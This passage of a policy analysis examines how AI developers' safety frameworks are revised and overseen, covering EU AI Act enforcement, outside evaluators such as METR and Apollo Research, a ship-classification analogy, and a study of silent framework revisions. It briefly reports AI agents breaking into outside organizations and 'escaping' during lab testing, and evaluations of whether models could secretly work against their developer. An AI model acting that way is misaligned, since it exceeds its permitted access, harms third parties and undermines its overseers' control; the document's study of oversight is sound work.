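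The Commission could deal with this in a particular case with a procedure borrowed from competition law. Before it requests measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Christoph explains that if the company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. The procedural rules let it reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments. For example, if OpenAI promised not to raise a certain threshold and the Commission made that promise binding, it would be a small approved baseline that OpenAI couldn't change by itself.

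### Signatories, older models and staff

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Christoph. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also lists Microsoft. Meta, the most prominent company that hasn't signed, still has to comply with Article 55, but it hasn't promised to write changelogs, assess its framework every year or send updates to the AI Office within five business days.

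The Commission tries to make signing the Code attractive. It has said that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail. This may persuade a company that wants to avoid paperwork. But a signatory that found the rules for updates inconvenient could presumably leave the Code and accept the extra requests instead.

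The Act also gives companies until August 2, 2027 to bring models into compliance if they put them on the European market before August 2, 2025. Developers replace their leading models quickly, which limits the effect of this delay. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the 2025 cutoff, and the most capable models of 2026 are all newer than GPT-5.

Staffing could be a bigger problem. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A recent amendment to the Act also gave the AI Office more work, including supervising AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model.

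The AI Office has help from a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels may matter most for change control, since an employee can explain the real reason a company dropped a test.

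The Code gives companies five days to deliver an update but sets no deadline for the AI Office to read it, so officials could fall behind developers that revise their frameworks often.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, one set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety and security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies.

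The attack on Hugging Face soon became the main subject. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models broke into three outside organizations during testing. On October 14, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, adds that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

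On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* reports that the replies arrived on November 24.

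In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined Anthropic or OpenAI.

The Code asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. It therefore seems to cover the attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside most of SB 53's definitions. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies didn't always know what their own agents were doing. An authority that relies on company reports will miss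 incidents that the companies don't notice.

The cases may also depend on whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the European market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

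If the lawyers are right, the gap is large for change control. A company could relax its rules for internal testing, and the Commission might have no power to act until the model reached the market. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, but a company can't extend the Commission's legal powers by making a promise under the Code.

None of these reports mentions the Commission asking about changes to safety frameworks, although OpenAI had begun rewriting its own in August. The Commission may have asked privately. Its public efforts have focused on accidents, which are more urgent and easier to explain.

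### Is this nearly a licensing regime?

There is a good case that the Code supplies much of the structure. A signatory can't put a model with systemic risk on the European market until it has a framework, a full risk assessment and a report for the AI Office. The AI Office can then examine the model as closely as the company's own staff can, demand safeguards and remove it from sale. In an emergency, it can block a model before proving its case. The lost sales would put pressure on a developer, much as a long shutdown does on a nuclear operator. A company with large European revenue might therefore consult the AI Office before making a controversial change to its framework, even though the law doesn't require it to. If that became routine, the AI Office would have something close to the power to approve changes in advance.

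The case against is that a licensed company needs its regulator's approval, while an AI developer in Europe can proceed unless the AI Office objects. If the office is busy, short of staff or unsure of its legal position, the release goes ahead and the new framework takes effect. The office receives the baseline, but its acceptance isn't required, whereas a new reactor can't start operating until the NRC approves it.

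The Commission also has to build a case before it can impose a fine. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, but the whole process can take much longer. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. An AI developer could revise its framework many times in that period.

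The case against seems stronger for changes to frameworks, and the case for seems stronger for dangerous models. The Commission has nearly all the authority it would need to remove a model from the European market, but it has to be willing to use it. For a framework, the Code supplies good records and quick notice, but a change still needs only the company's own approval. The Commission's reluctance to act could also weaken the threat of enforcement. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

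## Can third-party review take the regulator's place?

Outside organizations already review AI developers' safety work, and some have excellent access. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has agreed to get a reviewer's consent before weakening its safety framework, and most reviews cover models, not frameworks.

An outside reviewer at the factory with the pressure vessel could do three jobs. It could test the relief valve, check whether the crew followed the factory's rules when they installed it, or judge whether raising the valve's setting from 10 bar to 11 leaves enough margin. At an AI developer, the reviewer could test a model, check whether the company followed its framework, or judge whether a change to the framework weakens it. Only the third job is change control. A company could pass every test and follow its current framework each year, even as the framework got weaker.

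### External review at Anthropic

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the risks are acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls these reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

Outside review could help, but Anthropic requires it only when a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic redefined that threshold in July 2026, which also changed when outside review is mandatory. In other cases, the company says it will work toward regular reviews, which it describes as an experiment.

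The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, a power Anthropic gave it in April (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust had not requested a review of the August report.

Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice. The policy excludes organizations with a financial interest in Anthropic, and says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. It doesn't specify who pays them. Reviewers receive the report with only legally required redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticize the company freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

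The outside reviewers can't delay a release, however. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The reviewers get the report at about the same time as the board, so they may still be reading it after the model goes on sale. Anthropic says it will try to move toward having outside reviews finish before the board's review.

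About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the board approved a revision and that the change log recorded it, but would have no reason to ask whether the revision was a good idea.

The risk reports come closer to change control. Each one must describe noteworthy changes in Anthropic's safeguards since the last report and how they affect the overall risk, and an outside reviewer can dispute that account. The reviewer could catch a company that replaces a safeguard with a weaker one without changing its policy. But the reviewer would see the change only after it was made, and the reports don't have to cover changes to the policy's wording.

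### A completed review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Opus 4.6 was already too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

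The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so one who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the most reassuring answer.

Five employees initially gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said so, and objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR wrote a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct this.

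METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. Even without fully automating research, AI systems could accelerate progress dangerously if they ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report (METR, 2026).

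This is a good result for outside review, because no member of the public could have found the miscounted answer. A reviewer can get a company to correct its claims without having the power to block anything. Anthropic had also revised an earlier report, on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, by the time METR (2026) published its review of that report in March.

But the review was slow. METR began on March 6 and published its findings on May 8. METR also depended on Anthropic's permission, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove any text, but METR wants future agreements to let companies make only redactions.

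METR's job was to check claims about models. Anthropic rewrote its entire safety policy in the month its risk report covered, but METR didn't assess the rewrite in its review.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

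Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* cited unnamed sources who said that in earlier negotiations, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

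Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

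Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also developing a middle tier, in which evaluators see more and can publish without approval.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

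METR can now see almost as much of Anthropic as an inspector would. It can report on the company's practices as well as its models, so it could compare what Anthropic does with what it has promised in its policy. It could also publicly criticize a revision that weakened the policy. But Anthropic doesn't have to consult METR or wait for its opinion before revising the policy.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But banks can't remove those inspectors, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a leading AI developer.

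Krell may be right about auditing the whole company, but reviewing changes to a framework takes much less work. Anthropic's policy is about 17 pages without its appendices, and the company publishes comparisons between most versions. One person could read a revision in an afternoon and list the commitments it weakened. Judging whether a weaker commitment was justified would take longer. Six people could probably do it, but they lack the authority to make the company wait for their review.

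### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope; a second assessment is under discussion |
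| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehavior | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

These investigations are useful, and no law forced OpenAI to allow them. But as thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also don't cover changes to those commitments. Transluce may get somewhat closer in early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect model release decisions.

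OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The limit on using what employees say would matter a great deal when reviewing changes to a framework, since the real reason for dropping a test may never be written down.

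Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but one of those fired said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

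### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

The word "or" leaves companies a wide choice. An auditor normally compares a company's conduct with a standard, while an evaluator can test a model without considering what the company promised. OpenAI says its four agreements carry out its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, even though none of the four evaluators is assigned to examine OpenAI's framework.

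CNBC reports that the companies had not yet settled how to fund the reviewers, how much access to give them or whom they would report to. A signatory can choose its own reviewer and agree on a narrow assignment. The accord gives the reviewer no power to delay a model or a new version of a framework.

### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, so a developer could no longer avoid review by not inviting a reviewer. But the audits may do little for change control, depending on which standard the auditor applies.

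The Decoder groups SB 315 with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. SB 53 makes developers follow frameworks they write themselves. If an auditor also checks a developer against its own framework, the developer can change the standard. It could delete a test from the framework in January, release several models without running it, and get a clean audit in December.

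When Anthropic doubled its testing interval in 2024, it also disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late under the old rule. No auditor was involved, and three days hardly matter, but an auditor who returned a year later and applied the current policy would have measured Anthropic against the longer deadline. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges that the company has always been able to revise its policy.

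An annual audit wouldn't be prior approval, but it could keep a series of small changes from going unnoticed if the auditor also had to compare the framework with the version from the last audit and report every commitment that had become weaker. Zhu's six criteria would make a reasonable checklist.

California's two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, focus on auditors. As a bill, AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state, that people have a way to report auditors' misconduct, and that auditors avoid financial conflicts with the companies they audit. These protections are sensible, but they don't give auditors a firmer standard for judging a company.

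The original version of SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Each organization would have had to submit to the state a plan for managing risk, and could have revoked the certification of a model that no longer met its requirements. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defense against some lawsuits.

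Under that version of SB 813, an AI developer could not have rewritten the standard, because it belonged to the certifier. The developer would also have lost something valuable if the certifier withdrew its approval. Ship owners have long worked under a similar arrangement.

### How ship classification works

Ship classification societies are private organizations that write technical rules for ships and check whether ships meet them. They began in the 18th century, when insurers who did business at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London wanted to know the condition of the ships they insured. Their register grew into Lloyd's Register, which still classes ships. Members of the International Association of Classification Societies class more than 90 percent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

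The owner of a new ship chooses a society and pays it. The society approves the drawings, inspects the construction and, if all is well, gives the ship its "class". Surveyors then inspect the ship every year and examine it much more thoroughly every five years. If they find a defect, they can make the ship's class conditional on a repair by a certain date.

A ship owner can do routine maintenance alone, but needs the society's approval for modifications that affect the ship's class. To lengthen the hull, for example, the owner sends the plans to the society before starting, and a surveyor checks the work. If the owner goes ahead without approval or misses an important survey, the society can suspend the class and eventually withdraw it.

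This is real change control because the classification society has approved a baseline, the original design, and must consent in advance to any modification that affects the ship's class. Its surveyors need the owner's agreement to board, but the ship will lose its class if the owner keeps them off.

The classification society can't forbid a ship to sail, but losing class is costly because insurers and lenders rely on it. Under standard hull insurance terms, cover ends automatically if the society suspends or withdraws class, although a ship at sea usually remains covered until it reaches port. Banks that lend against ships also generally require them to stay in class.

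Governments add to the pressure through SOLAS, an international treaty on safety at sea that requires ships to meet the structural and mechanical standards of a recognized society, or equivalent national standards. The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, often lets the society issue safety certificates on its behalf. Officials in a foreign port can detain a ship without valid certificates.

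Ship classification partly supports the functional claim. A private reviewer approves changes in advance, and owners take its decisions seriously. Flag states also hold something close to a licensing power, because they can withhold certificates that a ship needs to trade. But classification was normal practice long before the SOLAS rule on class, which dates only from the 1990s, and insurers seem to have been able to provide much of the pressure on owners without that rule.

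### Does it matter who pays?

One objection to private reviewers is that they may be lenient to keep their clients. A strict ship classification society may lose customers to a more lenient one, and a developer may not invite back an AI evaluator that embarrasses it.

Good evidence supports this worry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced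 their pollution.

Shipping has had the same problem. In 1998, the owners of an aging oil tanker, the Erika, moved it from another classification society to Italy's RINA. The following year, the ship broke in two off the coast of Brittany and caused a huge oil spill.

The best reply is that a reviewer paid by its client can still be useful if the client can't easily shop around and the reviewer is penalized for bad work. The major ship classification societies now require an owner who changes society to deal with overdue surveys and repairs, and the new society gets the ship's records from the old one. A French court convicted one society, RINA, over the Erika oil spill, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. The European Commission can fine a society up to 5 percent of its turnover for serious failures or withdraw its recognition.

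These protections are far from perfect. Spain sued another classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping, after the tanker Prestige sank in 2002, and lost in the American courts. But shipping has ways to punish a negligent reviewer, which voluntary AI review mostly lacks.

METR's review of Anthropic also shows that a reviewer can be critical while the company holds a veto. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic allowed it. However, METR agreed that the risk was very low, so publication did the company little harm. A harder test would be METR concluding that a model on sale was too dangerous, or that a new version of the policy should not take effect.

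Using nonprofits with their own money wouldn't remove the conflict entirely, because AI evaluators also need access. METR can't do its work at Anthropic if the company takes back the computers. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may hesitate for the same reasons as one that depends on it for fees.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a fairly simple improvement. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developer could assign the reviewers and occasionally have a second team repeat a review. Random assignment would be difficult because few AI evaluators are qualified, but someone other than the company under review could still choose the reviewers.

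### What would make a bad review costly?

Currently, the main consequence of a bad review for an AI developer is embarrassment. Embarrassment has some effect, since METR got Anthropic to correct its claims, but it probably wouldn't stop a company from weakening a commitment that was delaying an important model.

Insurance is less promising for AI than it was for shipping. Insurers can estimate what a badly maintained ship will cost them because they have records of thousands of sinkings, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, which suggests they would rather avoid the risk than supervise it. A rich developer might also choose to go without cover, whereas an uninsured ship would struggle to find cargo or enter many ports.

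A large customer, such as a bank or hospital, could insist on a contract that let it leave without penalty if an agreed reviewer objected to a change in the developer's safety framework. One customer would have little influence, but a developer would find it hard to refuse if most of its business customers demanded the same clause. The customers would first have to agree on a reviewer and on what counts as weakening the framework.

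The law could also attach consequences to the review. The early version of SB 813 would have used the threat of lawsuits, since a developer that lost its certificate would also have lost its legal defense. In Europe, the AI Office could respond to a reviewer's objection to a framework change by immediately using its existing power to demand documents. The reviewer would only need permission to share its findings with the office.

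Amodei himself doesn't think private review is enough. According to The Decoder, in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. His proposal would give a failed test serious consequences, but it applies to models. A developer could still weaken its framework without the agency's consent as long as each new model passed.

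## What has happened when AI developers revised their frameworks?

In a study of silent revision, Zhu found that when AI developers revise their safety frameworks, they loosen existing commitments about three times as often as they tighten them, and that readers usually can't tell from the announcement exactly what changed.

Anthropic's best-known change came in February 2026, when it publicly dropped its commitment to pause, regardless of what its competitors did, if it lacked adequate safeguards. Because the change and the reasons for it were public, the case is useful for examining which arrangements could have stopped it.

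### Changes that developers did not announce

Twelve developers published frameworks after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Zhu collected the public versions. Seven had issued more than one version. The study compares twelve pairs of consecutive versions, matching each commitment in the older text with its counterpart in the newer one and noting any additions, which produced 710 entries. It counts statements worded anywhere from "must" to "may" as commitments.

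For each material change, the study asks whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about it. There are three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's 2026 changelog states that its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partially announced.** Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't tell the reader that the discussions became less frequent.
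- **Silent.** OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The 2025 version of its framework has only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the difference.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify. Let *M* be the number of material changes, *P* the number that were partially announced and *S* the number that were silent. The strict rate counts a partial announcement as silence, while the lenient rate does not:

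*strict rate = (S + P) / M*

*lenient rate = S / M*

Developers published some account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were not announced at all, giving a lenient rate of 30 percent. Adding the 134 changes that were only partially announced gives a strict rate of 64 percent (252 of 392). xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

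| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that loosened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
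| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Longer accounts didn't identify many more of the changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

Across all twelve pairs, developers changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75 percent). A relocated commitment remains only in another document or in a list of recommendations.

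Developers were also less open about these changes. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, but on the lenient reading the figures were close, at 33 and 30 percent. Developers usually mention the subject of a weakened commitment but are less likely to say that they weakened it. Zhu doesn't accuse them of hiding anything, since changelog writers may just be more interested in what they have added.

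The 75 percent figure doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. It excludes 173 new commitments, and it counts a change that loosens a commitment as a weakening even if the change also tightens that commitment in another way. It also gives the same weight to a minor loosening and to the removal of a promise to pause.

### How reliable are these figures?

The study's biggest limitation is that Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Claude models did the first round of classification and all the independent checks. Zhu already had a hypothesis when writing the rules and settling the disagreements, and acknowledges this problem.

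The models' classifications mostly agreed on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, but agreed less on how well a developer had announced a change. On this last question, two Claude models that had not taken part in the first round scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the final classifications and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion is 0.667.

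Rechecking the disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent. The strict rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text, and falls to 49 percent if all the changes in one section of a framework count as a single change. A safer estimate is that developers fail to clearly identify roughly half to two-thirds of their material changes.

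Two revisions by Anthropic, which makes Claude, account for 165 of the 392 changes. Leaving them out would lower the share of weakenings from 75 percent to 67, so there is no obvious sign that the models favored Anthropic.

The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five after it. That is disappointing for a transparency law, but eight revisions are far too few to show whether SB 53 had any effect. The five also include Anthropic's version 3.0, which the company doesn't treat as its framework under SB 53.

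### A threshold that lost its number

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Before September 2025, a model reached the threshold if it had resulted, or could result, in AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version reads "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels.

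Suppose AI progress averaged 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 16 in 2025, and a new model would raise it to 20. Under the old wording, the model reaches the threshold because 20 is twice the earlier rate. Under the new wording, the company could count 2025 as past progress and compare 20 with 16, an increase of only 1.25 times, which the company might not consider substantial. The threshold can therefore rise as progress speeds up.

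The years 2020 to 2024 set a fixed baseline, as 10 bar does for the factory's relief valve. Google DeepMind could reply that "2x" was only an example, so it never promised to use that number, but that reply would not apply to the baseline years.

The thresholds quoted in Zhu also differ in wording. The old one covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new one covers a model that "has been used" in this way. Read literally, the new threshold is reached only after the acceleration has happened, so it gives no advance warning.

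### Should developers have to list every change?

SB 53 requires developers to justify material modifications to their frameworks, and the EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy both with a general description. Zhu instead proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text.

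Under this proposal, a developer could also comply by publishing a redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has done this for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. The redline for version 3.1 marks 15 passages, six of which are only editorial. The other nine contain five material changes, and Anthropic didn't say whether two of these strengthened or weakened its commitments. A redline of a complete rewrite would presumably mark almost every line, so a plain list of changes would be more useful.

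Listing the changes would take a developer little extra work, since its staff have to know what they are changing. The list would also be easy to check. In Europe, the AI Office already receives every version of a signatory's framework and could make its own list for comparison. In California, a company that left an important weakening of its framework off the list might violate the ban on misleading statements.

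The list would also make a sorting test much easier to apply, because a regulator with limited staff could skip the changes that strengthen the framework and examine the rest.

### Which document does SB 53 bind?

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said this would be its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Version 3.0 of the policy also leaves SB 53's requirements to separate documents, in a footnote on the meaning of catastrophic risk.

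The law therefore seems to require Anthropic to follow the compliance framework, but not the better-known policy. But a court might not accept the company's labels as final, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements could also apply to claims in either document.

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". But the compliance framework's history is hard to follow. Its changelog lists four versions from December 2025 to July 2026, and Zhu found that the first three were no longer on the website that had hosted them.

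The second version, dated March 2, 2026, revised the risk tiers in all four of the framework's risk categories. Anthropic said it made the change "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to keep the original available, and a reader without a saved copy can't tell whether the company raised or lowered the tiers.

By contrast, Anthropic keeps a public list of the old versions of its voluntary policy, several with redlines, so changes to that policy are easier to follow than changes to the legally binding document.

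Some commitments have also moved from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework. Before version 3.0, the voluntary policy called for security audit plans, which Anthropic expected to include regular testing by well-known outside experts. The compliance framework now says more briefly that Anthropic's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The announcement of version 3.0 didn't mention this move.

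OpenAI similarly separates its Frontier Governance Framework from its Preparedness Framework, and says the latter includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. It makes sense for a company to keep its most ambitious promises out of a document that could expose it to penalties, but those promises then get the least legal protection.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic changed the promise in more than one step.

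| Version | When Anthropic promised to stop |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures they required |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had or would soon have a highly capable model, lacked a strong safety argument, and had clear evidence that no competitor was close; the delay would last "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

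ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards against theft and misuse. Version 3.0 contains another promise to delay. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model without adequate safeguards, and a less careful competitor is two months behind. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to pause. Under version 3.0, neither promise applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to stop in what is probably the most dangerous situation, a close race with at least one careless company.

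Version 3.0 does add an internal check. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

Anthropic had already loosened the promise in October 2024, with much less publicity. Under version 2.0, if it couldn't put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. This may have been a reasonable substitute for a pause, but Zhu found no mention of it in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic instead wrote in the changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

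### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic gave three reasons for the 2026 change, in addition to its argument that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would take the lead.

The thresholds in Anthropic's framework were less clear than the company had expected. By early 2026, its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic therefore had only a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

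Governments had also moved slowly, and American politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than safety.

Finally, a single company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models might need. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

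Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Instead, it announced a weaker promise, which was more honest.

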